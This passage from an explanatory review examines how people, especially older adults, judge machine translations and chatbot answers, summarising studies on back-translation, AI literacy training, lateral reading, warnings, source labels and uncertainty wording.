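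Mehandru and colleagues gave 65 doctors who knew no Chinese a different task, deciding whether to hand a translation to a patient. The doctors judged Google's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from real discharge instructions, first without help and then with it. For help, 35 doctors saw the Chinese translated back into English by the same system. The other 30 saw a label from a quality-estimation program, which predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a human one. Bilingual doctors had already decided which translations were adequate and how much harm the errors could do.

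On a score that rewarded confident right decisions and penalised confident wrong ones, doctors who saw quality labels improved from 11.2 to 19.6, while those who saw back-translations improved only from 7.9 to 8.6. But back-translation was much better at exposing dangerous errors. For a sentence about two antibiotics and their doses, 94% of the doctors who saw a back-translation correctly withheld the translation, compared with 53% of those who saw a label. Labels did better on adequate translations, which suggests that back-translation made doctors wary of good translations as well as bad ones.

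Doctors who had back-translations still made mistakes. On a warning to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin, only 31% of them decided correctly, compared with 23% of doctors who had labels.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested people without medical training. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether 20 translated sentences about COVID-19 were safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Half of them were. Participants decided once without help and again with one of four kinds:

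| Help | Final decisions right | Changed from right to wrong | Left wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from both texts | 77% | 8% | 15% |
| Back-translation | 72% | 7% | 21% |
| A language model's written assessment | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| Suspect words highlighted in the Spanish | 65% | 10% | 26% |

All the methods except the highlights significantly improved decisions. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and even the best method left many mistakes. Most participants recognised good translations more easily than bad ones. The written assessments misled people most often, yet participants rated them just as helpful as the question tables.

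This test favored back-translation. The researchers had planted the errors in human translations, so the program that translated the text back had not made them and was not especially likely to undo them. In ordinary use, the same program often translates in both directions and may undo its own errors.

The three experiments are compatible. Back-translation does little to help people write something better, and it makes them overconfident. It is more useful for deciding whether to send a text at all, especially if the translation contains a crude error. Users should stop if the back-translation doesn't match what they wrote, but a match is only weak evidence that the translation is correct. None of the experiments included a separate analysis of older people. The method also doesn't suit someone who has received a letter in a foreign language, because they can't read the original to compare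 it with the back-translation.

### Scores, questions, second systems and plainer sentences

People can use a quality score without knowing either language, which makes it attractive for less technical users. But the score covers the whole sentence, so one wrong word in a fluent sentence may barely lower it. In Mehandru and colleagues' study, bilingual doctors judged nine translations to be at least moderately risky for patients. The program gave two of them its best label, five the middle one and two the worst.

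Newer programs may be better at judging translations. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that, on some tasks, language models' ratings matched human ratings as closely as human ratings matched each other. But human raters often disagree, and a model that matches them on ordinary errors may still miss a rare, dangerous one.

The question tables that worked best for Ki and colleagues focus on facts. A language model writes questions about the original, such as how long someone should isolate, then answers them from the original and from the back-translation. If the answers differ, something has probably gone wrong. The method catches a changed fact only if one of the questions covers it. It would miss the "hold" error, because both English texts contain the same word. A user could avoid this by giving a chatbot only the Spanish text and asking whether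 the patient should take the medicine tomorrow. An answer of "yes" would reveal the mistake, if the chatbot read the Spanish correctly.

A second translation system is most useful for text the user receives. The woman with the tax letter can ask two chatbots to translate it and compare the English versions. If one says she must pay by 3 May and the other says she will receive a refund, she knows which sentence to ask about. For text she sends, she can use the second system to translate the first one's output back into English, which makes it less likely that the back-translation will hide a mistake. But different models often share errors, and both may leave out the same awkward phrase or misread the same idiom.

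Writing more plainly prevents translation errors, so fewer have to be caught afterwards. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material*, "Stop smoking" received full marks in Spanish and Chinese, while harder sentences scored lower. "Stop taking the kidney medicine until we phone you" is far less ambiguous than an instruction to "hold" it. If the Spanish still came out as "keep taking", a back-translation would probably show the mistake.

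Rewording the original text can improve a translation, but it can also make it worse. One participant in Zouhar and colleagues' study improved a sentence by changing "English" to "English language", because the program had translated "English" as the word for an Englishman. Another changed "has expired" to "is out of date", which made the Czech ungrammatical and old-fashioned. Writing plainly also doesn't help users who need to translate a letter that someone else wrote.

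More careful instructions to the chatbot can also help, but they don't fix every problem. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* describes a study of scan reports translated into Hindi. Better instructions raised one automatic score from 0.098 to 0.281, but doctors still found omissions that affected the diagnosis.

### No translation, a relative or an interpreter

A bilingual person can catch all these kinds of error, including a reversed "hold", by comparing the two texts. Many people have nobody to ask, or would have to wait. Martos and colleagues report that a professional translation of a hospital document commonly takes several days. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language.

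Without an imperfect translation, these patients would often have none. Khoong told Kurtzman that Google Translate was "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all", and this is surely true of most instructions. A patient who can't read the page won't learn when to come back or which symptoms are serious. But a patient who reads a mistranslation such as "keep taking the medicine" has no reason to ask a pharmacist, as they might if they knew they hadn't understood the page. A translation is therefore useful for an appointment time or the gist of a letter, but riskier as the only basis for taking a dose, meeting a deadline or signing a document. Hospitals in the United States are legally required to have a qualified person review critical translations.

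Relatives are the usual substitute. Feinberg and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that family members and untrained staff make medically important errors more often than professional interpreters do. A daughter who speaks both languages well at home may not know the word for "kidney failure" in either. She may also soften bad news or answer for her father, and he may leave out a symptom he doesn't want her to hear about. A child is likely to know fewer medical words, and may have to tell a grandparent about a serious illness.

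No study described here compares relatives with apps directly, so it isn't clear which makes more errors, but they fail differently. A relative knows the patient, can ask what the doctor meant by "hold", and can admit not knowing a word. An app is available at night and lets the patient keep a medical matter from the family, but its translations never show which parts are uncertain. Where a relative is willing, it makes sense to use both, with the app translating the letter and the relative reading the original alongside the translation, as the Montreal woman's daughter does with her photos.

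Taira and colleagues recommend giving patients the English instructions and having an interpreter explain them aloud. A pharmacist, neighbour or relative can then check the details against the written original later. They also recommend "teach-back", in which patients explain in their own words what they will do. If a patient says she will keep taking her kidney medicine every morning when she should not, her answer reveals the mistake, whether a person or a machine made it.

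## What digital literacy changes, and whether training works

A patient who explains her instructions back to an interpreter still needs the interpreter to catch her mistakes. If she could judge a chatbot's answers herself, she could check what it told her about letters, tablets or boilers at any hour. This is the argument for teaching people about AI, and it depends on whether knowing more about AI helps them judge its answers.

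### Knowledge of AI and the wish to use it

The seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) mostly showed that people who know more about AI are less keen on it. When asked, between 64% and 74% of people in each of four groups predicted the opposite. The studies measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions rather than self-ratings. Among 234 students, each extra correct answer on a 25-question test was associated with a score 0.05 points lower, on a five-point scale, for willingness to have a chatbot help with written assignments. In a sample of 1,006 people chosen to represent the United States, low scorers were also more inclined to prefer AI to a human for five tasks.

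Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program can write a love poem is more likely to feel awe when it does. Low scorers still rated AI as less capable and feared it more than high scorers did. The link reversed for tasks that seem to need only logic or calculation, with high scorers keener on using AI. If this carries over to everyday questions, less technical people may find a chatbot more attractive for comfort than for help with a tripping circuit breaker, but none of the studies tested that.

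The link is also weaker for chatbots than for other kinds of AI. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed one of the seven studies, in which 401 paid online workers reported which AI tools they had used in the past six months. The estimated chance of never having used tools such as image generators and health apps was 50% for people with very low AI literacy and 82% for those with very high AI literacy. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the estimates were 27% and 35%. This smaller difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis, though it was in some versions with different control variables.

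Older people who know little about chatbots often don't use them at all. In *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia* (2026), researchers at the University of Strathclyde describe a survey of 286 people over 65 in the UK. About a third had early dementia or mild cognitive impairment (problems with memory or thinking that fall short of dementia). While 98% used web search, only 14% used generative AI, with or without these conditions. Of the 246 non-users, 35% had never heard of it, 46% had heard of it but never considered using it, and 3% had tried it and given up. Some wrote that they didn't know how to use it, and others that they didn't trust it. Even so, 69% would consider using it in future.

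These findings conflict less than they seem to. Tully and colleagues' students had just read a description of a chatbot, seen a sample of its writing and learned that it was free, whereas many of the British non-users had never learned that much about chatbots. Lack of knowledge may keep older people from using chatbots until somebody shows them one, and then make some of them too keen. In a discussion group after the survey, one participant saw a demonstration of ChatGPT lasting five to ten minutes and wanted to start using it straight away.

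Being able to tell a chatbot's good answers from its bad ones matters more than whether people use one. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their own chatbot literacy higher did better when the chatbot was wrong. However, Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which AI-literate ChatGPT users overestimated their own performance more than novices did.

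### Lateral reading, with a web page and with a chatbot

Courses on judging online information often teach lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others say about it. The page itself is a poor place to look for evidence, because the people who wrote its claims also wrote its "About us" section. The method goes roughly like this:

1. Open a new browser tab before reading the page closely.
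2. Search for the name of the website or the organisation behind it.
3. Look down the whole list of results before clicking on any of them.
4. Read what two or three independent sources say about the organisation, and then about the claim.
5. Go back to the page and decide whether to use it.

The second step, investigating the author, reveals almost nothing about a chatbot's answer, because ChatGPT's right and wrong answers both come from OpenAI. The reader has to investigate the claims instead. *Teaching Students to Doubt the Machine* (Yang and Lackie, 2026) divides this work into evaluating the tool, its claims and the sources it gives.

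Suppose a man of 78 takes ramipril for his blood pressure, and a chatbot tells him he can take ibuprofen for his sore knee. He could check the answer as follows:

1. He picks the claim that would do most harm if it were wrong. Here that is the claim that the two medicines are safe together, not the claim that ibuprofen eases pain.
2. If the chatbot named a source, he opens it to see whether it exists and supports the claim. Brookings' *Helping kids question what AI tells them* (2026) advises scepticism when a chatbot can't give a real source that the reader can find.
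3. He searches in neutral words, such as "ibuprofen with ramipril", because "ibuprofen safe with ramipril" may favour pages that agree.
4. He skips the AI summary above the results, which is another generated answer, and opens a health service's page or the leaflet from the box.
5. He notes where the sources agree and differ. The worksheet in lilyPD's *Lateral Reading with AI* (2026) has learners do this for four sources before they write a conclusion in their own words.
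6. If the sources conflict, or say nothing about someone of his age with his other illnesses, he asks a pharmacist.

The last step matters because a chatbot's answer is often about one person's case, which no web page covers. Searching can also backfire. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found that it can make people more likely to believe false news stories.

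The method also requires a good memory. In the Strathclyde survey, people with cognitive impairment were more likely to feel lost during a web search (an average rating of 2.4 out of 5, compared with 1.5 for the others) and were less sure of remembering what they were searching for. Phoning the pharmacist first may work better for them.

### MediaWise, a course from before ChatGPT

The most encouraging result for older adults comes from 2020 and concerns news. MediaWise, a non-profit journalism organisation, offered a standalone online course of about an hour that taught lateral reading and how to search for the origin of a picture. The course moved slowly and used television presenters familiar to older Americans. Moore and Hancock (2022), in *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience*, compared 143 people who took the course, whose average age was 67, with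 238 who did not. Both groups judged six headlines before the course and six different ones afterwards.

| Headlines judged correctly | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Course, all headlines | 64% | 85% |
| Course, true headlines | 52% | 88% |
| Course, false headlines | 75% | 82% |
| No course, all headlines | 55% | 57% |

Most of the gain came from true headlines, almost half of which the learners had misjudged at first. The course seems to have reduced their unwarranted suspicion, and they also reported looking things up more often.

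Moore and Hancock didn't assign people to the two groups at random, which weakens the comparison. MediaWise recruited the learners, while a survey company recruited the others, who began with lower scores. People who finish a course on false news probably care more about the subject than people who are paid to answer surveys. The headlines were also easier to check than much of what a chatbot writes, because a fact-checking website had already investigated all twelve.

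### Teaching older people about chatbots

Two small American projects have taught older adults about chatbots directly. *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* describes the first, in which the teacher was itself a chatbot, named Litti. The researchers built it on Claude for people aged 65 and over. Twelve residents of an assisted living centre, all 75 or older, spent about an hour with the team. Litti led them through tasks such as asking a health question and writing a birthday card, then gave lessons on cloned voices and ethics.

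Their average AI literacy score rose by 0.55 points, which the researchers describe as not statistically significant, and there was no control group. The person with the lowest starting score gained 2.18 points, while one of the highest scorers lost 0.36. Litti may have helped beginners most, but extreme scores also tend to move towards the average when people repeat a questionnaire. Participants liked the birthday cards and stayed wary of AI. One asked whether a course that makes people comfortable with AI can also make them cautious enough.

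In *Bridging the Cognitive Gap*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second project, a 90-minute workshop in a retirement community. It began with half an hour on what language models can and can't do. Residents then saw a demonstration of a chatbot for the community's events and menus, and spent 45 minutes trying it out. Of the 35 people who came, 25 completed surveys before and after the workshop, and more than half of those 25 were 80 or over.

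On five-point scales, residents' sense of understanding why the chatbot gave certain answers rose by 0.93 points, and their confidence in using AI rose by 0.63. Their trust in AI didn't rise significantly. Several wrote that they wouldn't rely on an answer without seeing its source.

The workshop did not test whether residents could catch a chatbot's mistakes. The team had also restricted this chatbot to the community's official calendar, so its answers were much easier to trace than ChatGPT's. People who left more confident could overestimate how well they understand an ordinary chatbot.

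### Trials that went beyond self-ratings

Controlled studies of how training affects people's choices have mostly involved younger participants. The largest with a fair number of older people is *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025). Its participants were 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education, about a fifth of them 65 or over. The researchers randomly assigned each person to watch a short animation, look at images with the same messages, or see neither before answering questions.

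Participants then rated how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT lower-risk health questions, such as what a blood test measures, and higher-risk ones, such as what their own result meant or whether they should see a doctor about their symptoms.

| | Animation | Images | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would ask lower-risk questions (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Would ask higher-risk questions (1 to 5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
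| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

Trust fell overall, but people became more cautious only about the riskier questions. Lee and See call this specificity. The effect on the riskier questions didn't differ significantly by age or health literacy. However, Ayre and colleagues measured intentions immediately after telling people which questions were risky. Participants didn't judge any answers, so the trial can't show whether they would have recognised a wrong one.

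*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) did test that, with 36 Estonian school students aged 18 and 19. Half spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The others read only a brief general introduction. All the students then saw ChatGPT's solutions to eight maths puzzles and decided whether to accept each one. Four of the solutions were wrong.

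Students who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right ones, compared with 19%, and this difference was statistically significant. The cost of such wariness grows as chatbots improve. If the same rates held for 100 answers of which 90 were right, the results would be:

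| | Full text | Brief introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Right answers rejected | 33 of 90 | 17 of 90 |

Readers of the full text would catch about one more mistake but also reject 16 more good answers. That could be worthwhile for a question about chest pain, but not for one about a dripping tap.

Practice may work better than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop in which they predicted whether a question would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and asked again. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had missed the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question, and half of these questions left out important information.

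After accepting an incomplete question, the trained pupils asked the chatbot a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also judged more accurately whether its answers were right, and their final scores were modestly higher. Leaving out key facts caused many of the failures in Bean and colleagues' medical trial, so this skill could help patients. But the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and teenagers in a classroom are in a very different situation from an 80-year-old woman describing her stomach pain. The pupils' ratings of their own AI skills also did not reliably predict what they did, which is a reason for caution about the retirement community's results.

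### Courses in libraries and at home

Many of the older people in the Strathclyde survey wanted help that libraries and charities could give. They asked for free library sessions, a demonstration followed by practice, and somebody with the time to explain. A 76-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease thought that people with memory problems would learn best from teachers with memory problems of their own.

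Libraries publish a great deal of advice on AI. Yang and Lackie surveyed 80 library web pages on AI literacy and found many checklists for evaluating information, such as CRAAP and SIFT, as well as lateral reading, which means checking a claim against other sources. In schools, Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* and a one-hour lesson by Mah, *How do I fact-check AI search results?*, teach pupils to use lateral reading to check a chatbot's claims. These materials show what teachers recommend, but published evidence that library or charity courses improve older people's judgement of chatbot answers seems to be scarce.

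The evidence on general computer training is better. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults* summarises a randomised trial by Arthanat with 97 people aged 65 and over in rural parts of the United States. One group received individual lessons at home for three months, and the other received none. At six months the two groups used technology at similar rates, but use then grew more among those who had taken the lessons, and they felt more comfortable with it. Home lessons can therefore reach people who would never travel to a class, and the benefits can take time to appear. The trial measured use and comfort but not judgement.

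### Why training may not be enough

Nobody knows how long the effects of lessons about chatbots last. Ayre and colleagues measured results in the same session, as did the studies of Litti and the retirement community workshop, and Clerc and colleagues waited two days. People with memory problems may well forget what they were taught. A 67-year-old man in the Strathclyde discussion groups said he would gladly attend a course but would have difficulty remembering what he had learned.

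The people who most need a course are the least likely to take one. Nine of Litti's 12 pupils had a master's degree or a doctorate, as did 18 of the 25 people surveyed in the retirement community. One participant in the British discussion groups thought training would be "money wasted on me at 80" and should go to younger people. Others said they already had too much technology in their lives.

Chatbots change faster than the materials used to teach people about them. Ayre and colleagues wrote their teaching messages between November 2023 and May 2024. By the time they published the trial, ChatGPT could include real sources in its answers, which removed some of the limitations they had taught people about. They expect the necessary skills to keep changing. Advice to ask whether a source exists will stay useful longer than a list of chatbot errors.

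Training can also make people suspicious of everything, as it may have done in Estonia. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which a lesson discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but didn't reduce the influence of particular false statements on their reasoning. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* reports that people urged to be sceptical of an AI's advice on classifying images tended to perform worse.

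MediaWise had the opposite effect, perhaps because it taught people how to check claims they doubted. The Estonian students learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but they could only find out which solutions were wrong by working through the maths. This explanation is a guess, since the two courses differed in almost every respect. If the studies had tested only false headlines and wrong solutions, MediaWise would look much less impressive and the Estonian text would look harmless.

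### Starting from what older people already know

Most of these courses treat older people as lacking something. Peng, Lee and Lim (2024), in *Leveraging Chatbots to Combat Health Misinformation for Older Adults*, call this the deficit model and argue that it leads to technology older people don't want. They instead ran five workshops in which 17 older adults described their own encounters with false health information, looked at existing chatbots and worked out how one could help.

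Participants said they had less trouble spotting false claims than managing their relationships with the people who passed them on. For example, a woman may know that her sister's miracle cure is nonsense but not know how to say so without a quarrel. Participants wanted a chatbot that could help with such conversations and teach them to reach their own conclusions instead of giving them a verdict.

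People can also spot a chatbot's errors when they have firsthand knowledge of the subject. An 82-year-old man with mild cognitive impairment told the Strathclyde researchers that he had asked a chatbot about an event he had taken part in. It gave a different account, then apologised when he objected. He said that if he had not been there, "I would have believed everything the machine told me."

A course could build on this by starting people with a subject they know well, where they can catch the chatbot's mistakes, and then asking how they would check an answer about something unfamiliar. No trial described here has compared such a course with an ordinary one.

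The 17 participants also distrusted technology companies, and doubted that governments could regulate them. Better lessons in checking answers would not meet that objection.

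## Warnings, sources and other changes to the interface

Most older people will never take a course on chatbots, but a company can change the interface for all its users in a single update. It can add a warning, link to sources, have the chatbot flag doubtful answers, or slow people down before they act. Few experiments on these measures included older adults, and many only showed people a picture of a chatbot and asked what they would do.

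### Warnings about mistakes

ChatGPT and Gemini display a short warning similar to "AI can make mistakes". The wording is the same under a recipe as under advice about chest pain, whether a company adds the warning by choice or because a law requires it.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether fuller information works better. All 500 participants read five prepared health conversations, on subjects such as arthritis and loneliness. The standard line was the only warning for 116 of them. The other 384 first went through a series of cards, each of which named a risk, gave an example of a bad reply and explained what was wrong with it. Some people saw cards about general risks and others saw cards about risks specific to health. Some also read about how language models work.

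Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among people who read the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the standard line. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones, while the explanation of how models work made no clear difference. Trust fell most among people who knew least about AI, the group that otherwise trusted chatbots most.

The researchers had also expected the cards to make people surer about when to use a chatbot. Confidence was practically the same with the cards (3.85) as without them (3.97). It rose only among people who already knew more about AI, and it fell among people who dislike effortful thinking. Some who became less sure may have learned that they had been too certain, but the written comments suggest that many people didn't know what to do with the information. They often wrote that they would be careful and check important answers, but rarely what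 they would check or how. One person took an example about privacy to mean that a chatbot could look up a real patient's medical records.

Nobody in this experiment had to accept or reject an answer, so we don't know whether lower trust would protect people from wrong advice, discourage them from following correct advice, or both. Because the comparison group also saw a warning, the results don't show whether the standard line has any effect. The cards are also much longer than most people would read before asking about a rash.

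### Source labels and a prompt to check

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test with older people, reported in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*. They recruited 200 adults aged 60 and over in mainland China through community centres, clinic waiting rooms and WeChat groups. The average age was about 67, and roughly 60% had never used an AI chatbot.

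Participants looked at two phone screenshots, each with a question and a chatbot's answer. One was about a travel or service decision and the other about poor sleep and daytime tiredness. Half of the participants saw only this text. The other half also saw, below it, a row of labels such as "authoritative source A" and "public service information source", and a short message that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for the reader, with advice to check authoritative sources and consult a professional where appropriate.

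| | Ordinary screen | With labels and message |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to check (1 to 7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to follow the answer (1 to 7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Trustworthiness of the chatbot (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| Understanding of the answer (0 to 8) | 6.32 | 6.33 |
| Opened "source information" | 27% | 42% |

The changes in intention to check and in trustworthiness were statistically significant. The additions didn't make the screen harder to read or understand, and they worked about equally well for people with high and low self-rated digital literacy. That is encouraging, because extra text on a small screen could easily have confused people.

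The last row is the only one that records what people did. After answering the questions about each screenshot, everyone could open a small panel labelled "source information". More people opened it in the group with the additions, but that group also happened to have more college-educated people (30% against 14%). After Yu and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Opening the panel was also a very weak form of checking, since it took one tap and showed only a brief neutral text.

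The researchers used generic labels to avoid presenting invented citations as real ones. As a result, participants never had to do the hard part, judging whether a source is good and supports the answer. In a real product, "authoritative source A" would be worse than no label, because it implies that a reliable source supports the answer without identifying it. Trust fell slightly in this study, perhaps because the message beside the labels counteracted them. Yu and colleagues always showed the two together, so they can't separate their effects.

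Because participants saw screenshots, they also didn't type a question, wait for an answer or see the same message over and over, after which many people would probably have stopped reading it. The message told people to check, and the next questions asked whether they would, so some may have given the answer that seemed expected. Both of the chatbot's answers were sound, so people who became more cautious had no errors to catch.

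About a third of the participants had help from a relative or an interviewer, who could read the screen aloud, including the message. Among the 134 who managed alone, intention to check was 4.70 with the additions and 4.50 without, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. The smaller sample may explain that, but a spoken warning may also be harder to ignore than a printed one.

### Real links, explanations and visible contradictions

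*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* comes closer to everyday use because its 308 American participants got real links and had to choose an answer. They were given difficult two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional chatbot gave its answer either alone or with a paragraph of supporting detail, three links, or both. Half of its answers were wrong.

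| | Answer alone | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Opened a link after a wrong answer | – | – | 28% | 22% |
| Would ask a follow-up after a wrong answer | 65% | 28% | 47% | 26% |

People were more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when it came with an explanation. Because the explanation satisfied them, far fewer wanted to ask anything else. Links alone made people more likely to accept right answers and clearly less likely to accept wrong ones. When an explanation came with the links, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw the answer alone.

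Only about a quarter of participants opened a link, though that is far more than in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where people hardly ever followed the chatbot's own links. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the linked pages. Others treated the presence of links as a sign of quality, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers without any. The links in the experiment were real and relevant, but relying on their presence is risky because a chatbot can also attach a real link to a claim that the page doesn't support, and someone who never opens it will be falsely reassured.

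The best design depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 such questions right and people accept its answers at the rates in the table. They would accept about 66 right answers and 7 wrong ones with links alone, and about 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones with links and an explanation. Accepting six more right answers and one more wrong one is worthwhile for questions about recipes, but perhaps not for questions about medicines. The rates come from unusually misleading questions, so the real numbers would differ, but a design that helps people accept more right answers can still lead them to accept more wrong ones.

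Three of the 12 wrong explanations were inconsistent. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted these answers less often than wrong answers with either a consistent explanation or none. Showing the reasoning can therefore help people spot a mistake, but only if the mistake is visible in it.

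The researchers suggest that chatbots could highlight contradictions in their answers. This could help older people in particular, since someone who has forgotten the start of a long answer won't notice that the end contradicts it. But many wrong answers are consistent, and a reader who gets used to highlights may take their absence as a sign that the answer is right.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

A chatbot can also state its uncertainty in the answer itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The studies of warnings and source labels couldn't show this because nobody in them had to decide whether an answer was right.

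The exact phrase matters a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, so each is probably based on only about 25 responses. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, but the gap between the first row and the others is too large for that. People seem to take "most likely" almost as a promise, which fits Denecke and Gabarron's finding that a "probably" in the middle of a reply made little difference.

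Phrases such as "I'm not sure" help only if the chatbot uses them mainly for answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose that 10 of its 100 answers are wrong and that it says "I'm not sure" before 20 of the 100, including 7 of the wrong ones. A user who checks only those 20 will examine 7 of the 10 mistakes. If the chatbot added the phrase to 20 answers at random, checking those 20 would cover about 2 of the mistakes. If it added the phrase to all 100, the user would have to check every answer, and would more likely ignore the phrase instead.

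Microsoft tells designers that wording such as "I'm not sure" can reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and that companies should test them with a product's actual users. Those users are rarely the retired people who might need the wording most. Someone already nervous about technology might hear "I'm not sure" and give up on a chatbot that is usually right.

### Percentages and reasons

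An assistant can also express its uncertainty as a number. Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, asked 23 people aged 65 to 78 what they thought of this and other ways for an assistant to explain itself. The participants were eleven couples and one woman. She and one member of each couple had mild cognitive impairment.

They looked at storyboards in which an AI robot called Rosey reminded an older person to do something or warned of danger. When asked why, Rosey gave one of four kinds of reason. For a warning about smoke in the kitchen, these were:

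- a past conversation, in which the person had mentioned forgetting to turn off the stove
- a sensor, because the smoke detector had gone off
- an activity, because the person had gone to the laundry room while food was cooking
- a number, because Rosey was "about 95% confident" of having detected smoke

Participants found the confidence percentage least useful, both for warnings and for everyday reminders. "If she says she's 92% confident, I want to know based on what," one woman said. They preferred sensor readings in an emergency and past conversations for routine reminders. A few people with technical backgrounds didn't mind percentages, and one suggested replacing exact figures with broad ranges.

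Georgia Tech (2026) quotes Mathur saying that younger people like numbers in explanations and tend to rely on them too much, while older adults are the opposite. The interviews included no younger people, so that contrast depends on other research. Someone who distrusts an unexplained percentage may also still judge badly. Participants couldn't find out whether Rosey's reasons were right, so the interviews don't show which kind of reason would help someone catch a mistake.

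The participants' own suggestions may be more useful than their ratings. One couple, discussing an alert about a high heart rate, wanted the assistant to say that the watch had been unreliable before and could be wrong, and to ask whether the person felt all right. This would give the user the evidence, its weakness and something they can check immediately. A chatbot answering a question about pills could similarly say that it has assumed normal kidneys and ask whether a doctor has ever mentioned a kidney problem.

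Several people also wanted a short reason first, with more detail if they asked for it. This would suit people who lose track of long answers. But someone who reads only the short reason may miss a warning in the detail, so anything that could change the decision should come at the start.

### Who the chatbot claims to speak for

The largest differences in whether people followed wrong answers come from a small study of tone and identity, *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026). In it, 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, saw mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations in which a chatbot gave the same advice in four styles. The workers, whose official title is ASHA, were all women aged 29 to 57, with about 15 years' experience on average. The chatbot was neutral in the first style, cited figures about other workers in the second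 (such as "84% ASHAs in your block"), told a named colleague's story in the third, and spoke for the health department in the fourth.

The women said whether they would follow each piece of advice, half of which was wrong. Some questions had a clear official answer, such as when to give a vaccine. In others the official answer clashed with local circumstances, for example when a family opposed a hospital birth. In the clear-cut cases they followed 9.1% of the wrong advice from the health-department version and 57.1% from the version with figures about colleagues. The percentages imply these counts:

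| Style | Wrong advice followed, clear-cut | Right advice followed, clear-cut | Wrong advice followed, contested | Right advice followed, contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 of 18 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 15 | 12 of 14 |
| Figures about colleagues | 8 of 14 | 13 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 14 |
| A colleague's story | 18 of 20 | 9 of 12 | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Health department | 1 of 11 | 19 of 21 | 1 of 14 | 16 of 18 |

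The 9.1% is one answer out of 11. The questions were also not perfectly balanced between the styles, and one or two obvious mistakes could shift such small numbers. Still, the health-department style did well in both kinds of case, and the women didn't reject its correct advice more often.

The interviews may explain why an official voice made people more critical. One woman said the official style made her slow down and compare the advice with what she knew, which was how she noticed the mistake. She could do this because she had training and years of practice. A retired bus driver who asks about his heart tablets has no such training, and wrong advice in an official voice might convince him even more. A company also can't honestly present answers as a health department's without its approval.

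The women's order of preference was almost the reverse of how well the styles protected them. When they compared the styles in pairs, the colleague's story won 53 of its 61 comparisons and the health department won only 11. A company that chose a style by asking users which they preferred would pick the colleague's story, even though the women had followed 34 of 36 wrong answers when it was used.

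### Spoken answers and large type

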